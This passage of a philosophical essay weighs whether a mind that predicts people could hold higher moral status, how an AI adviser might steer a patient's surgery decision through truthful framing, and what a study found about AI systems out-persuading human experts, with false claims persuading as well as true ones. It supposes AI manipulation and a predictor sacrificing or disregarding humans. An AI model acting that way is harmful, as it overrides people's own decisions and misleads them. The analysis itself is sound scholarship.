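How worrying this is depends on how moral status works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* explains that full moral status involves a very stringent presumption against interfering with a being, for example by destroying it or experimenting on it. Many philosophers think of this status as a threshold, like the voting age, above which everyone has one vote however much they know about politics. Others think that moral status comes in degrees. In *Moral status, luck, and modal capacities*,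 Harry Lloyd discusses Shelly Kagan's view that it is morally worse for a human to suffer a harm than for a dog or a cow to suffer an equally severe one. Lloyd argues that people's intuitions support this view less than they seem to. If Kagan were right, a superior predictor's headache might matter more than the engineer's, even if both were equally painful.

Jeff McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, imagined "supra-persons", whose psychological capacities would exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the highest animals. He pointed out that few people really believe humans are inviolable. Most would accept the killing of one innocent person if that were the only way to stop murderers from killing a very large number of others. He assumed for the sake of argument that everyone sets this number at roughly 1,000, and suggested how it might change if supra-persons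 existed.

| Whom someone kills | Whom this saves | How many it must save |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary person | Ordinary people | About 1,000 |
| One ordinary person | Supra-persons | Perhaps 950 or 900 |
| One supra-person | Ordinary people | Perhaps 1,100 or even 2,000 |

McMahan claimed only that these figures are not implausible. By these figures, one supra-person would be worth about 1.05 to 2 ordinary people, a far smaller difference than most people see between their own worth and a pig's.

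The figures may not reflect moral status. McMahan also assumed that supra-persons would live longer and be capable of greater well-being, so each of them would lose more by dying. The philosopher Tom Regan made a similar point in 1983 about a case in which four people and a dog are in a lifeboat that can hold only four. He held that the dog had the same inherent value as the people, but that they should throw it overboard because death would harm it less. By the same reasoning, a supra-person might have the best claim to a place in the lifeboat because it had the most to lose, not because it had a higher status or could predict the other passengers.

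If supra-persons did have a higher moral status than people, it might be because status rises in proportion to some capacity, such as the capacity for autonomy. But people differ in how reflective and self-controlled they are, so sacrificing some people would then be easier to justify than sacrificing others, and McMahan knew of nobody who believed this. Alternatively, there could be a second threshold above the one that separates people from animals. All people would still have the same status, higher than any animal's, but all supra-persons would have a higher status still.

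Allen Buchanan doubted that there could be a second threshold. McMahan reports his argument that someone who became better at practical reasoning, or at giving and accepting reasons, would be an enhanced person, not a new kind of being with a higher status. People already differ greatly in these abilities without differing in moral status. On this view, the superior predictor would have the same abilities as we do to a greater degree, and would be our moral equal.

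McMahan suspected that Buchanan was right about this, but thought that enhancement might also produce capacities that people don't have at all. He suggested that supra-persons might experience other individuals' mental states directly, while reflecting on them from their own point of view. He also suggested that they might have libertarian free will, the kind that requires determinism to be false. Many philosophers think that people lack it, and some think that the idea is incoherent. But if it is coherent, and supra-persons had it, they would have what many people have thought sets humans above animals. They could then truthfully say that they have a freedom people lack. A child could say this about them just as truthfully, because it would depend on what people lack rather than on how much the observer knows about them.

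McMahan conceded that these speculations prove nothing, but he was suspicious of the view that there is a single threshold, with all humans above it, all animals below it and nothing higher. It seemed to him "too congenial to be true".

How people treat other animals is a test of these ideas, since people are the superior observers in that case. It doesn't suggest that predictability lowers moral status. A guide dog is much more predictable than a rat, and most people treat it much better. When people defend their treatment of animals, they usually say that animals lack self-consciousness or can't act for reasons.

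But the practice doesn't fit those capacities either. McMahan observed that most people would accept killing a chimpanzee if its organs could save a human life, but nobody suggests doing this to a human being whose psychological capacities are no higher than the chimpanzee's. Membership of the human species doesn't explain the difference, because most people with secular moral views think it can be permissible to kill a human fetus. McMahan concluded that people don't have a coherent understanding of what gives them their own status. Most people behave as if moral status had a threshold, but nobody has found a capacity that puts the threshold where people want it. The view that status comes in degrees fits the belief that killing a chimpanzee needs more justification than killing a mouse, but not the belief that all people are equal.

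McMahan wrote that most people, judging by their behaviour, think almost any human interest can justify sacrificing an animal, even the pleasure of a slightly nicer meal. A supra-person could cite this as a precedent for sacrificing humans. Someone who thinks superior capacities are enough to justify sacrificing animals would have trouble explaining why the supra-person was wrong, but someone who thinks the animals' interests already make it wrong could object to both sacrifices in the same way.

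People might also lose something without losing any status. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* notes that adults think they may set up political institutions that are too complicated for children and closed to them. Beings capable of much more sophisticated cooperation might claim a similar right to set up institutions that people couldn't take part in. The comparison is somewhat reassuring, because adults who deny children the vote don't think they may experiment on them. Still, the loss would be serious, and it would result from the gap between the two kinds of mind, so the observer's intelligence would make a difference here.

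### The predictor's own choices

A predictor that has to decide how to treat people is also making a choice, and this gives people an argument against it:

1. While the predictor is deciding what to do, it has to treat more than one option as open to it.
2. Its decision may itself be determined, and a still better predictor may be able to foresee it.
3. So if the predictor thinks that it really chooses, it can't also think that being determined or predictable is enough to rule out choice.
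4. To deny that people choose, it therefore has to find some other difference between itself and them.

The predictor could stay consistent by denying that it makes choices either. *Agency is bugs and uncertainty* raises the possibility that a superintelligence that could see into itself perfectly would ascribe much less agency to itself. But such a mind couldn't look down on people for being automatons. It would also still have to compare its options before acting on one of them, which is choosing in Drescher's sense even if the mind denies that it chooses.

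The fact that options are open only from the inside doesn't justify treating the predictor and the engineer differently either. The predictor's own options are open to it because it hasn't finished deciding, while the engineer's aren't open to it because it already knows what she will do. But a traveller who calls only the place where he is standing "here" doesn't conclude that other people are nowhere. Similarly, the predictor can work out that the engineer's options are open to her for the same reason that its own are open to it.

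The predicting mind could also point to a real difference between itself and people. For instance, it might revise its own goals, which most people seldom do. This is consistent with the argument as long as the difference is in what the two minds can do, not in which one can predict the other. The same rule applies to people. Someone who thinks her own choices are real, even though they may be determined, can't deny that a chess program chooses just because she understands how it works.

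Being able to choose isn't enough for moral status, though. A chess program chooses moves, and few people think they owe it anything. A longer version of the argument would start from what the predictor wants for itself. If it thinks others would wrong it by overriding its decisions, it must have a reason. If the reason is that it has aims it cares about, then people have such aims too. If the reason is that its aims are grander than ours, it is again claiming that human agency is too slight to count, and it has to defend that claim.

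The predictor might insist on its own moral claims and recognise nobody else's. Strawson described a milder case, the "moral solipsist", who sees himself as unique. He demands regard from everyone and admits that they have a claim to his, but is never indignant when one of them wrongs another. Strawson thought that even this was barely conceivable in a human being, because resentment, indignation and guilt have common roots in human nature. A predictor that was the only one of its kind might have no such roots, so Strawson gives no reason to think that it would avoid solipsism. A solipsistic predictor would be making an exception of itself without a reason, which would be a strange failing in a mind that is supposed to reason better than anyone else.

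### Whether it could, should or would care

A predictor could care about human choices if it had the concept of a choice and could care what happened to someone else. It would probably have the concept, since even Dennett's Martians had to think of themselves as agents. It might find personal resentment and gratitude harder to feel, because nothing people did could harm or benefit it. But Strawson noted that much of what people resent or welcome is the attitude others show them, as in an insult or a kindness, and even an invulnerable mind might dislike contempt. It also wouldn't have to be vulnerable to feel indignant on someone else's behalf. The objective attitude allows pity and some kinds of love, so a predictor that never went beyond it could still be kind to people, though it would care for them as most adults care for a baby.

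Whether the predictor should care about human agency depends on what gives something moral weight and on whether those grounds apply to every mind. Kant thought the moral law binds all rational beings. Philosophers who follow Hume think a reason to act always depends on something the agent already wants, so a predictor with no concern for people might have no reason to acquire one. Even on Hume's view, people would still have aims and suffer when others thwart them. An indifferent predictor wouldn't be missing any fact about them, and its indifference wouldn't show that their choices were less real.

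Whether such a mind would care about human agency depends on its psychology, which we can't infer from its ability to predict people or from arguments about what it should do. People are again the nearest example. Someone who understands cattle well can tell what will frighten them, and may use this knowledge to spare them distress or only to get them into the slaughterhouse faster.

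## What respect for a choice requires of a mind that can steer it

Even a predictor that cared about human choices could hardly advise people without also steering them, because it would know roughly what they would do as a result of anything it said.

### Three true descriptions of an operation

Suppose the engineer has to decide whether to have a heart operation, and she consults an adviser almost as good as the superior predictor. It knows how likely she is to accept after anything it might say, though it can't foresee her answer with certainty. It can describe the risk in three true ways, or it can say nothing. The probabilities here are invented.

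| What the adviser tells her | Probability that she accepts |
|---|---|
| "Ninety out of a hundred patients survive" | 0.90 |
| Both the number who survive and the number who die | 0.55 |
| "Ten out of a hundred patients die" | 0.20 |
| Nothing | 0.40 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) mentions some evidence that real patients are more likely to choose an operation when they hear it has a 90% survival rate than when they hear it has a 10% fatality rate, though both figures describe the same risk.

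Among a hundred patients like the engineer, 90 would accept after the survival message and only 20 after the death message. So at least 70 would accept after the first message but refuse after the second. A perfect predictor would know whether the engineer was one of these patients. If she was, it would determine her answer by choosing which message to give her, even though she would still think the matter over and decide. Saying nothing wouldn't avoid this, because the predictor could foresee the effect of silence too.

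Some philosophers think that influence of this kind is innocent because nobody can avoid it. They defend "nudges", which are subtle influences meant to help people choose better without forcing them. A doctor has to describe the risk somehow, and even if she gives both figures, one has to come first. The encyclopedia answers with the example of a man travelling to a job interview on a train so crowded that he is bound to bump into people. He deliberately bumps a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. The shove is still wrong, even though he couldn't have avoided bumping into people.

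Unlike an ordinary passenger, who doesn't know whom he will bump into or what will come of it, the adviser knows what effect its words will have, so it can't use ignorance as an excuse. It needs a way of choosing its words that doesn't push the person into a decision.

### Whether true statements can manipulate

Most accounts of manipulation describe it as bypassing a person's reason, tricking her, or pressuring her. The adviser tells no lies, but under each account, a person can manipulate someone without lying.

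Taken literally, bypassing reason would mean something like the popular idea of subliminal advertising, which makes people buy a drink without thinking. The adviser does nothing like this. The engineer thinks about the figures, and the adviser's forecast depends on how she thinks, just as Omega's did. But Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation more loosely as hidden influence, which the person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The survival message fits this definition because the engineer knows what she heard, but not that she would probably have refused if the adviser had mentioned the deaths instead. Critics object that nagging and guilt trips are manipulative even though they are obvious. If the critics are right, manipulation doesn't have to be hidden, but hidden influence could still be one form of it.

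The philosopher Robert Noggle described manipulation in 1996 as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, attention if it dwells on something that matters less than the rest, and fear if the danger doesn't warrant it. A true statement can therefore trick someone, as the death message would if it made the engineer picture the ten deaths so vividly that she forgot the ninety survivors. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this trickery account the most influential one, but argues that it fails where it matters most. The account's supporters also disagree about whose standards count. If the manipulator's do, an adviser that sincerely thought terror was the right response to the operation would not be tricking anyone by causing it.

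Pressure can also work through true statements. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if his patient doesn't take a drug. The patient isn't convinced that he needs it, but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. The doctor may well be telling the truth about his feelings. None of the adviser's three messages attaches a penalty to refusing, so this account doesn't apply to them. It would apply if the adviser truthfully added that a refusal would disappoint it.

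Claudia Mills wrote that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers", so a bad reason will do as well as a good one if it works. Shlomo Cohen thinks the concept of manipulation includes the idea of operating someone like a mechanism. The engineer treats her thermostat this way when she turns the dial. But predicting what would move someone is different from manipulating them. The adviser could foresee that a reason would persuade the engineer and still offer it because it was a good reason.

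Saying that the engineer made the decision herself would be a poor defence. Massimo Renzo argues that manipulators leave a person's ability to respond to reasons intact and exploit it for their own ends. Sarah Buss argues that manipulation usually doesn't deprive people of autonomy, because they still make their own choices, and that much of it, as in courtship, is harmless or even valuable. Her argument makes it harder to say exactly what the engineer would lose, but most patients would still want to know if their surgeon had chosen his words to get them to agree.

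### Rules for choosing what to say

Even if the adviser follows the rule of saying whatever informs her best, it can still steer her choice. The rule favours giving both figures, but one has to come first. Suppose she would accept with probability 0.6 if the survivors came first and 0.5 if the deaths did. Both orders contain the same facts, so the rule doesn't settle which to use, and the adviser can shift the probability by ten percentage points. The same problem arises with every other fact it might mention, such as the pain, the cost or the length of the recovery. Telling her everything wouldn't solve it, because she would probably remember less from a three-hour briefing than from a ten-minute one.

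The adviser could instead tell her what she would choose to be told. She might want to hear the death rate first, or no figures at all. But if the adviser asked her, the wording of the question could steer her too. If it predicted her answer instead, its prediction would replace her choice about what to hear.

Her approval may also depend on which message she gets. She may be glad the adviser told her about the survivors if she then has the operation and recovers, and just as glad to have heard about the deaths if she refuses and lives comfortably for another twenty years. Since she could later approve of either message, the adviser can't use her later approval to choose between them.

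Choosing the message at random would keep the adviser's preferences out of the choice. If each of the three messages were equally likely, the patient would accept with probability (0.90 + 0.55 + 0.20)/3 = 0.55, the same as if she heard both figures. But she would hear only one message, and two times out of three it would be one-sided, so whether she had heart surgery might depend on which message was randomly chosen.

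The adviser would also have to decide which messages to include. If it added another true message that she would accept with probability 0.95, the average would rise to 0.65. And if it could foresee how the die would land, rolling it would be no different from choosing. Drawing lots makes more sense for deciding which figure to present first, since she gets the same facts either way.

A stricter rule would let the adviser influence her only through reasons she could endorse if it told her how the influence worked. Before using the survival message, it would have to consider her reaction if it added, "I'm putting it this way because you are more likely to agree if you don't think about the deaths." She would probably be annoyed, and the message would lose much of its effect. But the adviser could explain why it was giving her both figures without weakening their effect.

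This rule identifies much of what is objectionable about steering, but it is too strict in some cases and too lax in others. A nurse who speaks softly to calm a frightened patient might calm him less if she announced what she was doing. People dress up for job interviews to make a good impression, and hardly anyone calls this manipulation, although one smart outfit is little evidence of what they are usually like. But a patient who trusted the adviser completely might endorse any influence it described to her. And if the adviser actually disclosed its methods, the disclosure would itself have a foreseeable effect.

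### Declining to use a forecast

The adviser will know the likely result whichever rule it follows, but it may still be able to keep this knowledge from affecting what it says. A theory about equality suggests how. *Respect and the Basis of Equality* (Carter, 2011) asked in what sense people are equal, given that they differ in every ability that might earn them respect. The political philosopher John Rawls had suggested that equality rests on a "range property", which everyone who reaches a certain level of an ability has equally, just as everyone who reaches the voting age has an equal right to vote.

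Carter thought Rawls had not explained why the ability to reason, if it matters enough to put people above the line, should stop mattering once they are over it. His answer was that respecting people involves looking no further once we see that they have the minimum. We then treat them as "opaque", paying attention to what they do outwardly as agents and refusing to evaluate how good their underlying capacities are. He called this refusal "evaluative abstinence", and the attitude is known as opacity respect.

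Opacity respect would require the superior predictor not to rank the engineer's judgement against her neighbour's, or against its own, when deciding how to treat her. The predictor could still believe that some of them reason better than others. Carter (2021) pointed out in *Basic Equality Revisited* that there can be moral reasons to consider only whether people reach the minimum, even if they differ above it. But the theory needs a further argument about where the minimum lies, so by itself it doesn't rule out McMahan's second threshold above the human level.

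Bennett (2018), in *Intrusive Intervention and Opacity Respect*, adopts Carter's view that opacity respect requires us not to act on what we know about how well people reason, but allows us to know it. This is a reply to another objection, that a predictor can't practise opacity respect because it already knows how well everyone reasons and can't decide to stop knowing it.

Bennett compares this with what the legal philosopher Joseph Raz called exclusionary reasons, which are reasons to disregard other reasons. If a father with authority over his daughter tells her to do the dishes, she isn't supposed to weigh his instruction against everything else she might do for the next ten minutes. Similarly, a tactful guest who can see that her hosts have been arguing may disregard what she has noticed and go on talking about the garden.

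Carter was concerned with ranking people's capacities, but Bennett's version also covers steering. Bennett asks whether the state should make dangerous repeat offenders take drugs that would stop them committing crimes. He thinks this would violate respect, because the authorities would have to act on knowledge of how to alter someone's behaviour, and people who relate to each other as equals don't use such knowledge in this way. He accepts that the state may forcibly treat someone who would otherwise spread a deadly disease, and he leaves open whether the consequences of not drugging an offender could ever be bad enough to make doing so necessary.

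The adviser would be useless to the engineer if it had to ignore everything it knew about her mind. It needs to know that she is comfortable with percentages and that her neighbour isn't. A surgeon may have to check whether a confused patient can understand an operation at all. In *Basic Equality and Contexts of Opacity Respect*, Carter takes up the objection that opacity respect is not always an appropriate attitude.

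Christopher Nathan worried that Carter's theory of opacity respect would rule out many everyday assessments of other people's capacities. Carter (2019), in *Opacity Respect, Bureaucracy and Philanthropy*, replied by distinguishing two versions of the theory. In the first, only the state and its citizens owe each other this kind of respect. In the second, individuals must also avoid evaluating each other's basic capacities as agents, and the state must ignore certain less basic ones too. An adviser that talked to millions of patients would resemble a state more than a neighbour, which is a reason to hold it to the stricter standard.

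A workable rule might let the adviser use what it predicts about the engineer's understanding, but not what it predicts about her answer. Suppose she would remember half of the important facts after either one-sided message, and four fifths of them after hearing both figures. An adviser that considered only her understanding would give her both. To check that this was its reason, a technician could alter a stored number, as the engineer did with the robot at the junction. He could make the adviser expect her to accept with probability 0.2 after hearing both figures, and then with probability 0.9. If it gave her both figures each time, it had a forecast of her answer but didn't use it to choose what to tell her.

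People would find it hard not to use what they know, because it tends to affect what they say whether they mean it to or not. Developers could build a machine that keeps its forecast of a person's decision away from the part that chooses the words, so an artificial mind might be better at this than we are. The separation would not be perfect. If the engineer panics and stops listening when she hears about deaths, the adviser can't predict what she will understand without learning something about what she will decide.

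Declining to steer a choice can also harm the patient. Suppose the operation is the right choice for all hundred patients by their own standards. Ninety would accept it after hearing only the survival figure, but only 55 would after hearing both figures. By giving both, the adviser would knowingly let 35 patients refuse an operation that it could have persuaded them to accept.

Few philosophers think that manipulation is wrong whatever the consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where she hid a bomb. One view is that there is always a moral reason not to manipulate people, but a great enough benefit can outweigh it. On this view, the adviser might be justified in using the survival message to save the engineer's life, but it should first look for a way to save her that she would not resent if she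 found out.

### How well AI systems persuade people

Nobody has built an adviser like this, but AI systems already change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared these systems with human experts in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations.

In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with a person or an AI system that argued for the proposal, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI system about a neutral topic.

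The human persuaders were randomly chosen members of the public, professional canvassers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. All the groups except the random one competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how many points each group moved people compared with the control group, and how much further the AI systems moved them.

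| Human persuaders | Points they moved people | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching took about eight hours. Debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have said at any point in their own earlier conversations. Their improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

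In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a control conversation. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model, increased it by 21.3 pence.

These systems are still far from the imagined predictor. In the policy experiments, the researchers instructed them to persuade people by providing information, not to forecast what a particular person would conclude. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI systems reply at about the debaters' length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The advantage therefore seems to have come from writing more and faster, not from a deeper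 understanding of the other person.

Even at full speed, they persuaded only 48% of the people who had started out opposed to a proposal. Five to ten months later, the average shift produced by the AI systems had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The model's effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

It is harder to tell whether the conversations helped people make up their own minds. People tended to move more when a persuader made more checkable claims. The AI systems made about 37 such claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Hackenburg and colleagues could not tell why the number mattered. Perhaps each claim added another reason, or a longer list was more likely to include one that a particular person found convincing. Either would be fairly close to ordinary reasoning. But people may have taken a large number of arguments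 as a sign of a strong case. If so, a long list of weak arguments might have worked nearly as well, which would be closer to trickery.

Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones and just as closely associated with people's sense of having learned a lot. People whose partner made more false claims were hardly more likely to think that their partner had made things up. So an adviser trying to inform people as well as possible couldn't judge its success by asking whether they felt well informed.

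Hackenburg and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems persuaded people to give up conspiracy theories, and others in which they persuaded people to adopt them. Luettgau and colleagues reported in 2026 that conversations with AI increased people's political knowledge as effectively as searching the internet. But an adviser can teach someone more facts and still steer her by choosing which facts to present. A better test of whether an assistant supports a user's own decision would be to give her an equally thorough and accurate case for the other side and see whether she still decided the same way.

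Software can steer large numbers of people without predicting what any individual will do. The encyclopedia describes an algorithm that tests versions of a website's content and notifications and keeps those that most increase a targeted behaviour, such as buying a product. Because the algorithm may have no intentions, philosophers disagree about whether it manipulates anyone. Michael Klenk's account allows that it does, because he defines manipulation as a kind of negligence, in which the manipulator influences people without caring whether the method shows them any reason to do what the manipulator wants.

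This algorithm would fail the test in which someone alters the adviser's stored numbers. If someone gave it false sales figures, it would switch to whichever version seemed to sell the most, because it selects only for sales.
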